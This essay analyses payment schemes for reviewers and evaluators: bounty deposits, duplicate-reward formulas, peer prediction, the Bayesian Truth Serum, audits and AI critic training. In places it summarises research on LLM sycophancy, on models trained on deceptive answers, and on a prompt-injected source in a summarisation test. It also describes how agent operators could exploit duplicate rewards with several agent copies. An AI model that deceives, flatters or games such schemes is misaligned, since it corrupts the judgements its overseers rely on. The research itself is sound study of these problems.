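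Whether a real but minor problem forfeits the deposit can determine whether objecting is profitable. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers assessed 45 findings from an AI scanner. They confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, considered 36 just bugs, and found the other 4 mistaken. With a $100 reward for each vulnerability and a $25 deposit on each finding, someone who submitted all 45 would lose an average of about $11 per finding if everything short of a vulnerability forfeited the deposit. If only the mistaken findings forfeited it, the submitter would gain about $9 per finding. A principal that wants to keep honest newcomers should return the deposit for real but minor problems.

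Even a small deposit can matter. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, from the security firm Sophos, counts 1,343 paid vulnerabilities among 7,091 submissions since 2017, or 19 per cent. With a $100 reward for each valid report and a $25 deposit lost on each rejected one, the average submission would lose its sender about a dollar. People who know their reports are better than average would still submit.

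Some projects charge a nonrefundable fee. A contest for Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana blockchain, drew 809 reports from 162 researchers. The reports contained only 127 distinct findings, and at one point 299 were waiting for review. BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt* explains that researchers must now destroy one SOL, a digital token worth about $100, for each report they want considered for a reward. Ethereum, another blockchain, also requires such a payment before its report form opens.

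If the reviewer loses a fee F whatever happens, she gains by reporting when

p > F / R.

Until 20 November, Firedancer doubled its usual rewards, to between $2,000 and $200,000. A report is then worth its fee if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of earning the smallest reward, or more than a 0.05 per cent chance of earning the largest. The fee discourages people who send hundreds of guesses, but hardly anyone with a reasonable suspicion. In the contest, 16 per cent of reports were distinct findings, so if each had earned even the smallest reward, the average report would have been well worth its fee.

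Duplicates are a greater risk to honest reporters. Ng (2026) notes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that reporters also lose the token when somebody has already reported the fault, and that almost half of the valid reports in the contest were duplicates.

A deposit that is refunded when an objection is upheld leaves successful reviewers with more money than a fee that sets the same threshold. To set a threshold of 0.2 with a $100 reward, the company could charge a $20 fee or take a $25 deposit. A reviewer who is certain that the fault she found is real keeps $80 under the fee and $100 under the deposit. However, a company that keeps forfeited deposits gains by rejecting valid objections. It could remove that incentive by destroying those deposits or giving them to charity.

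### Records, limits and proof

An accuracy record does little to deter newcomers, who have no reputation to lose. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a project rejects a report as baseless, but Stenberg found that this deterred only established users, since anyone else could open a new account. In a talk covered by the news site LWN, he said other measures had failed too. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could return the next day under another name.

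A person's record also takes many reports to become informative. A project that blocks anyone whose first ten reports all fail would block 60 per cent of people who are right one time in twenty, but also 11 per cent of those who are right one time in five. If blocked people can return with new accounts, the project has to treat honest newcomers with the same distrust as people it has banned. Waiving the deposit for a first report has the same problem, because when accounts are free, someone can file every report from a new one.

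Limiting how many reports each person can have open at once is gentler. A newcomer usually has only one or two, while someone with one strong suspicion and twenty weak ones has to send the strong one first. This limit also requires knowing who each reporter is. Ng reports that HackerOne began verifying reporters' identities in the third quarter of 2026, and that in October it gave customers more control over how many reports their public programmes receive. A cap on the total number of reports could shut newcomers out if a project gives the places to people it already knows.

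The maintainers of curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief at having time for other work. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private address. No emergency occurred, but he expected a backlog in August and didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. A month without an emergency is weak evidence of safety, because attacks can take much longer to come to light.

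Requiring proof may be the best filter where it is possible. Firefox's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) makes a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment. People can often supply one for a real fault, but not for an imagined one. Newcomers have to do this work, but they don't need to put up money or have a reputation. Automatic checks seem to help for the same reason. Proposed code changes to curl must pass about 200 automated jobs before a person looks at them, and curl had no comparable flood of these. But a test case is harder to demand from someone who objects to the reasoning in a scientific paper.

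Cheaper checking also reduces the deposit a principal needs. HackenProof, a bounty platform for blockchain software, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026 and said AI was sorting 70 per cent of submissions without human help. If AI cut the cost of the earlier check from $200 to $20, the right deposit would fall from $25 to about $2. The saving would be smaller if the AI also rejected valid reports, because honest reviewers would then need a better chance of being right before objecting.

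### Paying more for serious faults

Most bounties pay more for worse faults. The curl project paid roughly $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. If the deposit stays the same, a larger reward lowers the threshold. With a $25 deposit, the threshold is 0.45 for a $30 reward and 0.2 for a $100 reward. This is usually sensible, because a serious fault is worth checking on weaker evidence.

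The difference in pay also gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate. LWN quotes Stenberg complaining that every report arrives labelled "critical". If a reviewer is certain that a fault she has found is real but unsure how serious it is, and the company corrects wrong labels and pays accordingly, she loses nothing by always claiming high severity. The company could instead pay $30 for anything she labels medium, $100 for a high-severity fault that she labels correctly, and nothing for a medium fault that she labels high. She would then claim high severity only if she thought the fault was more than 30 per cent likely to be high-severity.

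Code4rena, which ran contests to find faults in blockchain programs, penalised reports that understated a fault's severity. Under its *Awarding* rules, a report that failed to identify or explain the fault's most serious consequence might receive only 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a full share. This rewarded thorough analysis, but it also gave researchers another reason to spend effort persuading the judge that a fault was more severe.

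### Dividing the reward for a shared discovery

When several reviewers find the same fault, the company gains little from the later reports. Dividing the reward equally among them gives each the Shapley value, because each is equally likely to come first in a random order. Code4rena reduced the total as well. If n people found a high-severity fault, each received

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

points, and for a medium-severity fault the 10 became a 3. The person whose report the judge chose for publication received 30 per cent more. Code4rena then divided a fixed prize pool in proportion to everyone's points.

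Suppose A alone finds one high-severity fault, B and C both find a second one, and the pool is $10,000. Without the publication bonus, A has 10 points and B and C have 4.25 each, so A receives $5,405 and B and C receive $2,297 each.

The formula pays well for reporting hard-to-spot faults like the one in the opening example. The fifth reviewer can expect 6.2 points for a valid report if each of her four colleagues has a one-in-five chance of catching the fault, but only 1.6 if each has a four-in-five chance. A bonus for matching the majority would instead favour reporting obvious faults.

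AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* describes a similar scheme in which AI agents find the faults. A high-severity fault starts with a weight of 16 and a medium one with 8. Each duplicate lowers the weight by 1, to a minimum of 4 for high-severity faults and 2 for medium ones. The agents that found the fault split its weight equally.

The documentation of a third contest platform, Cantina, contradicts itself. Its formula gives each finder

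10 / (1 + 0.8(n − 1))

points for a high-severity fault, which is 5.56 for two finders and 3.85 for three. But its worked examples give 4.5 and 2.7, which match a Code4rena-style formula with a factor of 0.9. Code4rena's *Historical info* shows that Code4rena itself once used 0.9.

| People who found the fault | Factor 0.85 | Factor 0.9 | Cantina's written formula | AgentArena's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
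| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 5.56 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.7 | 3.85 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 2.38 | 2.4 |

Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close. The Block's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* describes a difficult period for Code4rena's industry, so the closure is weak evidence about the formula. Cantina and AgentArena have published contest rules, but these don't show how many contests either still runs.

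Principals can also refuse to pay for what their own tools would find. Firefox reserves a seven-day window for its internal tools, because outsiders had been rushing to report the same bugs first. Code4rena used to open each contest with an hour-long competition between automated tools. It then showed everyone the best tool's report and excluded those findings from the main prizes. Both rules tie payment to what people add to the information the principal already has.

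### Submitting the same fault twice

Reducing the reward for duplicates is supposed to deter a *Sybil attack*, in which one participant poses as several to collect more reward. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, noticed that it doesn't always deter one. With a factor of 0.9, two people who find the same high-severity fault get 4.5 points each. If one of them reports it again from a second account, the fault appears to have three finders, and each account gets 2.7 points. The cheat then collects 5.4 points, while the honest finder drops from 4.5 to 2.7.

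At 0.85, the cheat's points still rise from 4.25 to 4.82. Because a fixed pool is divided in proportion to points, the cheat's income can rise by a larger percentage than their points. In the $10,000 example, a second account would raise B's income by 22 per cent, from $2,297 to $2,796. C's income would fall to $1,398, and A would gain $400 without doing anything.

To find a factor f that removes the gain, suppose m other people have found the fault. Opening a second account multiplies the cheat's points by

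2f (m + 1) / (m + 2).

With one other finder, this is above 1 whenever f is above 0.75. With nine others, f only has to be above 0.55. As m grows, the fraction gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, so the second account always loses points if f is 0.5 or less. Each further account also loses points if f is 0.5 or less, because going from k accounts to k + 1 multiplies the points by f × (k + 1)/k × (m + k)/(m + k + 1), and (k + 1)/k is never more than 2.

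The remedy penalizes honest reviewers. With a factor of 0.5, two reviewers who find the same fault get 2.5 points each, and five get 0.125 each. The fifth reviewer's expected reward for the obvious fault would fall from 1.6 points at a factor of 0.85 to 0.4. If that is too little to justify writing a report, each reviewer may leave the most obvious faults for someone else to report.

A factor of 0.5 also does not fully protect a fixed pool. When two people have found a fault and one of them cheats by adding a second account, the cheat loses 0.83 points and the honest finder loses 1.67. A cheat with more than a third of all the points can still profit, because their share of the pool rises. The company could prevent this by paying a fixed price per point, but then it would not know the total cost in advance.

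Someone who opens a second account without knowing whether anyone else has found the fault will lose points if nobody else has and gain points if somebody has. The next table shows these changes and, in the last column, how likely it must be that one other person has found the fault for the second account to be worthwhile. That column uses the threshold for objections, with the loss as D and the gain as R.

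| Rule | No other finder | One other finder | Second account pays if another finder is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.9 | 10 → 9 | 4.5 → 5.4 | 53% |
| Factor 0.85 | 10 → 8.5 | 4.25 → 4.82 | 73% |
| Factor 0.5 | 10 → 5 | 2.5 → 1.67 | Never |
| AgentArena's rule | 16 → 15 | 7.5 → 9.33 | 35% |
| Cantina's written formula | 10 → 11.1 | 5.56 → 7.69 | Always |

Cantina's written formula would reward even a lone finder for cheating with extra accounts, and with enough of them the total would approach 12.5 points. Replacing 0.8 with 1 would remove the lone finder's gain by turning the formula into an equal split. But if somebody else has also found the fault, no replacement for 0.8 removes the gain, because the cheat's points rise with every extra account. Drastic Watermelon lists Cantina among the platforms that use the 0.9 rule, so the formula may be a mistake in the documentation.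 Under the 0.9 rule, a lone finder with two accounts would get 9 points instead of the 11.1 given by the written formula.

Live judging can also help cheats, because judges mark duplicates while the contest is still open. A participant who learns that two others have found the same fault can submit it from two more accounts and, at a factor of 0.9, raise their total from 2.7 points to 3.9. Keeping the number of duplicates secret until the end would make cheating riskier. Drastic Watermelon expects practical obstacles, such as identity checks and similarities in writing style, to deter more people than the formula does. These obstacles may be weaker when AI agents find the faults, since an operator can run several versions of the same agent and have each describe the fault differently.

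### Paid error-finding in science

Scientists have tried paying for objections on a smaller scale. In the Red Team Challenge of 2020, a group of psychologists paid five critics a fixed fee to look for flaws in one study, plus a further sum for each critical problem that a neutral arbiter confirmed. The ERROR programme, which began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays experts to check influential published papers, with a larger bonus for more serious errors.

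Both arrangements pay reviewers a fee for searching and a reward for upheld objections. Neither needs a deposit to prevent a flood of objections, because the organisers choose the reviewers. However, an unknown reader who has noticed an error may have no way to submit an objection.

### Training AI critics on upheld objections

AI developers can build the same prices into training. *ProCrit* (2026) trains one model to detect sarcasm in pictures with text, and a second model, the critic, to judge its answers. The critic gives each answer a score s. If 0 means full rejection and 1 full acceptance, its reward for judgement is

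1 − s if the answer is wrong, and s − 1 if it is right.

Rejecting a wrong answer outright earns 1, rejecting a right one loses 1, and accepting any answer earns nothing. The reward R equals the penalty D, so the critic does best to reject an answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. A developer who wanted a threshold of 20 per cent would make the penalty a quarter of the reward.

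The rule isn't a proper scoring rule, however. Like the unsquared penalty described earlier, it rewards exaggeration, so in theory training pushes the critic towards complete acceptance or complete rejection. That is fine if the developer only needs a decision, but a Brier score would be better if they want to use the scores as probabilities.

*ProCrit* also rewards useful explanations. A fixed copy of the answering model revises its answer after reading the critic's feedback, and the feedback gets no reward unless the answer visibly improves. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming by running the revised program in an isolated environment to check whether it works. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both correct judgement and improved answers in mathematics, and reports that training on examples alone was not enough to produce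 thorough critiques.

Rewarding the critic for improvement in the answer prevents it from earning credit with vague complaints, but a valid objection can go unrewarded if the answering model doesn't know how to act on it. The critic can also earn the reward by supplying the right answer without identifying the error. *ProCrit* addresses the first problem with a separate reward for judgement, so the critic still earns something for rejecting a wrong answer that the answering model fails to fix.

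## Paying evaluators when the right answer is unknown

The company could pay for objections because an engineer could confirm them. Some judgements take too much time or money to check every time, and others, such as whether a philosophical argument is convincing, may never have a settled answer. The principal must then base pay on the evaluators' reports alone. *Peer prediction* does this by calculating each evaluator's pay from how the reports relate to one another.

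The simplest version pays two reviewers whenever they agree. If both always say "sound", they earn the full reward without opening a program. If they work honestly and each is right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on only 68 per cent of programs (0.8² + 0.2²), so honest work cuts their pay by about a third. Consensus-based rules, such as paying for closeness to the median, have the same weakness.

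### Subtracting agreement across unrelated cases

If two reviewers always say "sound", their verdicts match even across unrelated programs. *Multi-task peer prediction* uses this to cancel the reward for agreement that doesn't depend on the program. The company pays the reviewers if they agree on one program, then charges them the same amount if one reviewer's verdict on a second program matches the other's verdict on a third.

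The table assumes that half of all programs are faulty, and that an honest reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the program is faulty or sound.

| What the two reviewers do | Agree on the same program | Agree across different programs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | +0.18 |
| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
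| One is honest, the other always says "sound" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they believe | 68% | 50% | +0.18 |

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, adapt this rule from earlier work on crowdsourcing. If both evaluators judge every case, the average score is

2π(1 − π) η₁η₂,

where π is the share of faulty programs and η is an evaluator's hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. The honest reviewers have η = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives 0.18. A reviewer who ignores the programs has η = 0 and earns nothing on average. Misreporting some verdicts also lowers η, so honest work pays best as long as the other reviewers are informative.

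The incentive is weaker when one verdict is rare. If only one program in ten is faulty, the average score for honest work falls from 0.18 to 0.065. The rule also can't distinguish honest reviewers from reviewers who all say the opposite of what they believe, although it is hard to see why a whole group would start doing that.

The reviewer in the opening example, who found a fault that her colleagues had probably missed, can expect to gain under this rule by reporting it. She thinks each colleague has an 18 per cent chance of calling the program faulty. If colleagues call only 5 per cent of all programs faulty, her expected payment is 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13 for saying "faulty" and 0.82 − 0.95 = −0.13 for saying "sound". Saying "faulty" has the higher expected payment, even though she will usually disagree with her colleagues, because her evidence makes them more likely than usual to call the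 program faulty.

However, if colleagues object to a quarter of all programs, mostly because of obvious faults, she expects −0.07 for "faulty" and 0.07 for "sound", so she would earn more by hiding what she found. The proof that honest reporting earns more excludes this situation by assuming that an evaluator follows the same reporting rule on every program. A principal can reduce the problem by comparing only programs of similar difficulty.

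### Choosing sources for a summary

Jiang and colleagues designed their scheme for AI search engines, which combine several web pages into one answer. The reward is a place in that answer, which the pages' authors want because it brings them attention.

The system randomly splits the pages into two groups. To score the pages in one group, a language model drafts a summary of the other group and breaks the draft into claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim, and the multi-task rule turns these positions into scores. The system writes the final summary without the pages that score below a cut-off. Because the claims come from other people's pages, authors can't raise their scores by filling their own pages with easy claims.

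The researchers tested the scheme on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with known answers, and ClashEval, which covers six topics such as news and drugs. For each question, a language model wrote seven sources. Four were faithful paraphrases of a reference text, and one was a very short text that gave the right answer. The other two gave a wrong answer, and one of these also contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the summary.

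| Method | Right answers, Natural Questions | Right answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Summary of sources that pass the multi-task rule | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement rewarded these four and ranked the source with hidden instructions above the truthful ones. The multi-task rule scored the four near zero and ranked the truthful sources highest.

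Five of the original seven sources had the right answer, and four of those paraphrased the same text, so the main experiment shows only that the rule can find a truthful majority. A page would gain nothing for correct information that no other page contains, because the claims it is scored on come from the other pages. It would lose points for correcting a common error.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

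The multi-task rule needs several comparable cases, but Drazen Prelec proposed a method for a single question in 2004, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each evaluator gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An evaluator earns more when their answer is more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use Prelec's score in the following form. An evaluator who gives answer a receives

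ln(xₐ / yₐ) + Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ).

Here xₖ is the share of the group that gave answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pₖ is the evaluator's own prediction. The first term is the *information score*, and the second is the *prediction score*, which is summed over all possible answers.

Suppose that 30 per cent of a large group call a paper "flawed", and that everyone predicted 15 per cent.

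| | Says "flawed" | Says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted share | 15% | 85% |
| Information score | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 |
| Prediction score | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.62 | −0.27 |

The prediction score is zero for an evaluator who predicted exactly 30 per cent and negative for everyone else, which gives evaluators a reason to predict as accurately as they can. With equal weight on both parts, the group's scores always add up to zero. A company would therefore add these scores to a basic fee, and evaluators couldn't increase their combined pay by colluding.

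Honesty pays because a reviewer's own opinion is evidence of what other reviewers think. Suppose that before anyone reads the paper, it is equally likely that 40 per cent of reviewers will see a flaw or that only 10 per cent will. A reviewer who sees a flaw thinks the 40 per cent case is 80 per cent likely, and so predicts that 34 per cent of the group will say "flawed". A reviewer who sees none predicts 22 per cent. The group's combined prediction is therefore always below 34 per cent, so a reviewer who sees a flaw expects "flawed" to be more common than the group predicted.

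If the others are honest, each reviewer expects a higher information score for telling the truth. A reviewer who sees a flaw expects 0.17 for saying "flawed" and −0.12 for saying "sound", even though she knows that she is in the minority. A reviewer who sees no flaw expects 0.02 for "sound" and −0.33 for "flawed".

### What the Truth Serum assumes

This result depends on several assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, although the principal doesn't need to know those beliefs. Reviewers must form their opinions independently, each with the same chance of seeing a flaw. Seeing a flaw must change what a reviewer expects from the others. Each reviewer must also try to maximise their own score and expect the others to be honest.

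A specialist may not fit these assumptions. Suppose she knows that only 5 per cent of reviewers have the training to see a flaw, while the group predicts that 15 per cent will say "flawed". She expects a score of ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.10 for reporting the flaw and 0.11 for saying "sound". The score rewards a minority answer only when it is more common than the group predicted, so it can penalise someone who knows that hardly anyone shares her view.

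The group must also be large. Suppose everyone in a panel of five predicts that 10 per cent will say "flawed", and four reviewers say "sound". If the fifth invents a flaw, her report alone raises the share saying "flawed" to 20 per cent, and she earns an information score of 0.69, compared with 0.11 for saying "sound". Prelec gave a formula for finite groups that avoids counting an evaluator's own report in this way. But that formula guarantees honesty only above a certain group size, and Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the principal can't calculate this size without knowing the evaluators' shared beliefs.

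### Training a language model on the score

A single language model can supply a large group of respondents. Mytsyk and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from one small model, SmolLM3-3B, and treated them as 64 respondents. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about the answer. Each response gave an answer and a predicted percentage. Training made high-scoring responses more likely, without using the right answers in the reward.

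Some responses will follow the user and others will follow the model's own knowledge. The researchers prove that if the predictions take this mixture into account, honest responses earn more on average in a large enough group, but they don't prove that training will make the model honest.

On 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23 per cent of the time before training and 4 per cent of the time afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points, so training seems to have made the model better at keeping its correct answers when the user's opinion was added, without increasing its knowledge.

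The researchers also tested three published methods that use the right answers. Two did about as well or better, while the third reduced switching only to 17 per cent. Ordinary training on examples with the correct answers reduced switching to 1 per cent, with about one eightieth of the computation. The Truth Serum makes more sense when there are no right answers to train on and enough computing power is available.

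The improvement also varied between models. Of four other models the researchers trained, only Phi-3 improved clearly on the true-or-false test. Its later versions gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion but were less accurate, so the researchers used the right answers to choose an earlier version. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their positions longer on average, and three of the gains were statistically significant. Each experiment ran only once.

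### Why some variants failed

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B on parts of the score and on related schemes. The table shows each reward's effect on how often the model switched its answer when the prompt asked only for an answer.

| Reward | Change in switching (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 |
| Information score only | +24 |
| Prediction score only | −14 |
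| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 |
| Randomised version of the robust rule | 0 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 |
| Being right, according to an answer key | −18 |

The information score alone does not reward accurate predictions. The model can earn a reward for any answer it gives more often than it predicts, and in training it converged on a single answer, with an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

The robust version has a better theoretical guarantee than the original because it makes honesty an equilibrium in groups as small as three, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest while the others are honest. But it rewards a response for matching a peer's answer, whatever that answer is, so responses that all shift towards the user's opinion lose no reward.

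The *Peer Truth Serum* also pays for matching a peer, but it pays more for a match on an answer that has been rare in the past. If past reviewers called 10 per cent of programs faulty, a match on "faulty" pays nine times as much as a match on "sound". The reviewer who found the hidden fault has an 18 per cent chance of a match if she says "faulty" and an 82 per cent chance if she says "sound", so her expected payment is about twice as high if she reports the fault. Reviewers don't have to make predictions under this rule, but a group can exploit it by agreeing to give the rare answer until it is no longer rare in the records.

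Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that giving rarer answers a higher reward reduces sycophancy, and that it matters less whether honesty is an equilibrium. Their evidence is limited. The robust rule compares each response with one or two others instead of all 64, so its rewards are much noisier, and that noise alone could explain the failures. The prediction score also worked almost as well as the full score, even though it doesn't depend on the response's own answer. The researchers can't explain this, but they suggest that the training prompt, which mentions a reward for answers that are more common than expected, may already discourage agreement.

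### Measuring the information in written answers

Reviewers usually give reasons, which don't fit into categories such as "sound" and "faulty". Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a written answer by how much it helps a language model, the "expert", to predict what another participant wrote. The score is

ln P(other answer, after reading this one) − ln P(other answer).

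If reading one answer raises the expert's probability for the other from 10 to 40 per cent, the first answer's reward is ln(40/10) = 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers that probability from 10 to 5 per cent, its reward is ln(5/10) = −0.69. The same calculation applies to real answers, which run to hundreds of words and have far smaller probabilities, and it doesn't require the expert to know which answer is right.

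In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to retrain it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion. The answers in the pairs came from four copies of the model, only one of which was told to deceive, so most answers were honest.

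A weak expert can be an advantage because, if it can't solve the problem itself, it has to rely more on the answer it reads. A misleading answer then harms its prediction more and gets a lower score. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

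The scores were less reliable for judging whether an individual answer was right. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. A principal without such questions couldn't tell whether the scores favoured right or wrong answers.

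*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) instead asks a language model whether two responses seem to describe the same source. True pairs, such as two summaries of one article, share a source, while mixed pairs are made by pairing summaries of different articles. The score is the share of true pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mixed pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 90 per cent of the true pairs and rejects 80 per cent of the mixed ones, the score is 0.70.

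The score estimates the information that a summary shares with an honest colleague's, which is called *mutual information* in information theory. Someone who distorts an honest summary without going back to the article can't add information about the article, so the distortion can't increase what the two summaries share.

The researchers tested the idea on ten translation, summarising and reviewing tasks, with about 30 kinds of response for each, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading. On the nine translation and summarising tasks, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one bad response 70 to 77 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. On one of these tasks, they also disguised the responses in four superficial ways, such as changing the case of every fifth letter, and the figure stayed between 71 and 76 per cent. When they asked the same model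 to judge quality and also showed it the source, the figure was only 54 to 67 per cent.

For reviews of scientific papers, the figure was only 54 per cent. Human reviewers' reports scored 0.82 on average, while AI reviews written with minimal effort, at the researchers' request, scored 0.89 and faithful AI reviews scored 0.90. That ranking would worry a principal who wants independent criticism. All the AI reviews came from one model, so they probably had more in common with each other than with a human reviewer's observations.

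Robertson and Koyejo caution that the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. They didn't test responses that deliberately include as many source details as possible, which could raise the score without making a review more useful.

### Misconceptions that everyone shares

Comparing reports can't reveal an error that every evaluator makes. Suppose all five reviewers use a checklist that labels a harmless function as dangerous. They submit the same reports as they would if the function really were dangerous, so any rule that uses only the reports must pay them the same in both cases.

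Language models are especially prone to this problem because they share so many errors. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, *Consensus Is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining models' answers by polling-like methods does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions. An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports this. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants earned more than honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. A much weaker expert was less vulnerable to deception, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

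Mytsyk and colleagues regard the 2026 findings as a reason to pay for surprise instead of agreement. But a misconception can also be more common than a group predicts. If 90 per cent of the group hold it when the group predicted 80 per cent, those who hold it get an information score of 0.12, while those who know better get −0.69. Mytsyk and colleagues also acknowledge that their training would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs, since it only trains the model to report what it believes.

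The multi-task rule can reward sycophancy. Suppose each program comes with a note of the client's opinion, which is equally likely to be "sound" or "faulty" and is unrelated to the truth. If all the reviewers follow the notes, they always agree on the same program and agree across different programs half the time. They therefore score 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest work, and anyone who works honestly among them scores zero. A principal who uses this rule must hide its own opinion and any other irrelevant clue that all the reviewers could follow.

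Letting experts vote on the right answer doesn't solve the problem either. *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues, 2023) simulates experts who make forecasts and then vote on which ones came true. The rewards are larger when the vote is closer to unanimous. The simulated experts moved towards the truth only if their bias stayed below a threshold.

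### Random audits

The principal needs information from outside the group to correct shared errors. An *audit* is an expensive check of a randomly chosen case against ground truth. If the company audits 5 per cent of programs and pays only for those, at 20 times the normal rate, reviewers earn the same on average as if it had checked everything, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. More generally, the company can use *inverse-probability payment*, dividing each payment by the probability of an audit. As long as reviewers can't tell in advance which programs the company will audit, the report that pays best on average under full checking still pays best on average.

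The drawback is that pay becomes much more variable. Under the scoring rule described earlier, the company pays $10 × (1 − Brier loss), and a reviewer who reports an honest belief of 0.7 expects $7.90.

| Scheme | Average pay | Standard deviation | Pay if audited and the fault is real | Pay if audited and it is not | Pay if not audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every program | $7.90 | $1.83 | $9.10 | $5.10 | – |
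| Audit 5%, multiply by 20 | $7.90 | $35.40 | $182 | $102 | $0 |
| Audit 5%, with a $7.90 fee | $7.90 | $8.20 | $31.90 | −$48.10 | $7.90 |

In the last row, the company pays a fixed fee of $7.90 for every program. When it audits one, it adds 20 times the difference between the normal payment and $7.90. This leaves the incentives unchanged and removes most of the extra variation. However, reviewers can now owe money, so the company would need to collect deposits from them.

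Over 100 programs, a reviewer earns $790 on average under all three schemes. The standard deviation of that total is $18 with full checking, $354 with simple multiplication and $82 with the fee. Reviewers who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. A cap on payments would be worse, because it can entirely remove the incentive to report accurately. For instance, if the company never pays more than $100 for one program, both audit payments in the second row become $100, and the reviewer earns the same whether or not her report was accurate.

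The company can audit disputed programs at a higher rate than unanimous ones. Suppose reviewers agree unanimously on 900 of 1,000 programs. Auditing 5 per cent of everything takes 50 checks, of which about 45 fall on unanimous cases. With the same 50 checks, the company could instead audit 32 per cent of the disputed programs and 2 per cent of the unanimous ones, multiplying payments by 3.125 for the disputed programs and by 50 for the unanimous ones. This would settle more disputes. But if a shared misconception affects one in ten of the unanimous programs, the chance that the audits miss it rises from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent. The unanimous cases still need some audits, because nobody has raised an objection that would lead an engineer to look at them.

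Paying reviewers for agreement on top of audit bonuses can make audits less effective. Suppose the company pays $10 times the multi-task score and all the other reviewers follow the client's notes. A reviewer who does the same earns $5 per program from this payment, while one who works honestly earns nothing from it. Honest work raises her chance of being right from 50 to 80 per cent, so the company would need to pay an average bonus of more than $16.67 per right verdict to make honesty worthwhile. If it audits 5 per cent of verdicts, the bonus would have to be over $333 for each right verdict it audits. Without the peer payments, the bonus would only have to compensate her for her effort.

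A company that can afford audits may therefore do better to base pay on them alone and use peer scores as a cheap warning sign. A reviewer with an unusually low peer score may be careless, or may have noticed what the others missed, and auditing a few of her disputed verdicts would show which. But the auditor must work independently, because an engineer who uses the same outdated checklist as the reviewers would confirm their mistakes.

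## Turning past contribution into influence

The company can also use checked answers to decide whose judgement to trust next time. It can give the best contributors more weight in its next verdict instead of paying reviewers for past contributions. This costs nothing beyond the checks.

### The contribution-weighted model

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, calculate each judge's leave-one-out contribution to the plain average on every past question the judge answered, and take the mean of those contributions. Judges whose mean is zero or negative get no weight. The others get weights proportional to their means.

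Suppose five reviewers have mean contributions of 0.06, 0.03, 0.01, −0.02 and −0.04. Their weights are then 60, 30, 10, 0 and 0 per cent. If the reviewers put the probability of a fault in a new program at 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted forecast is 0.63, while the plain average is 0.34.

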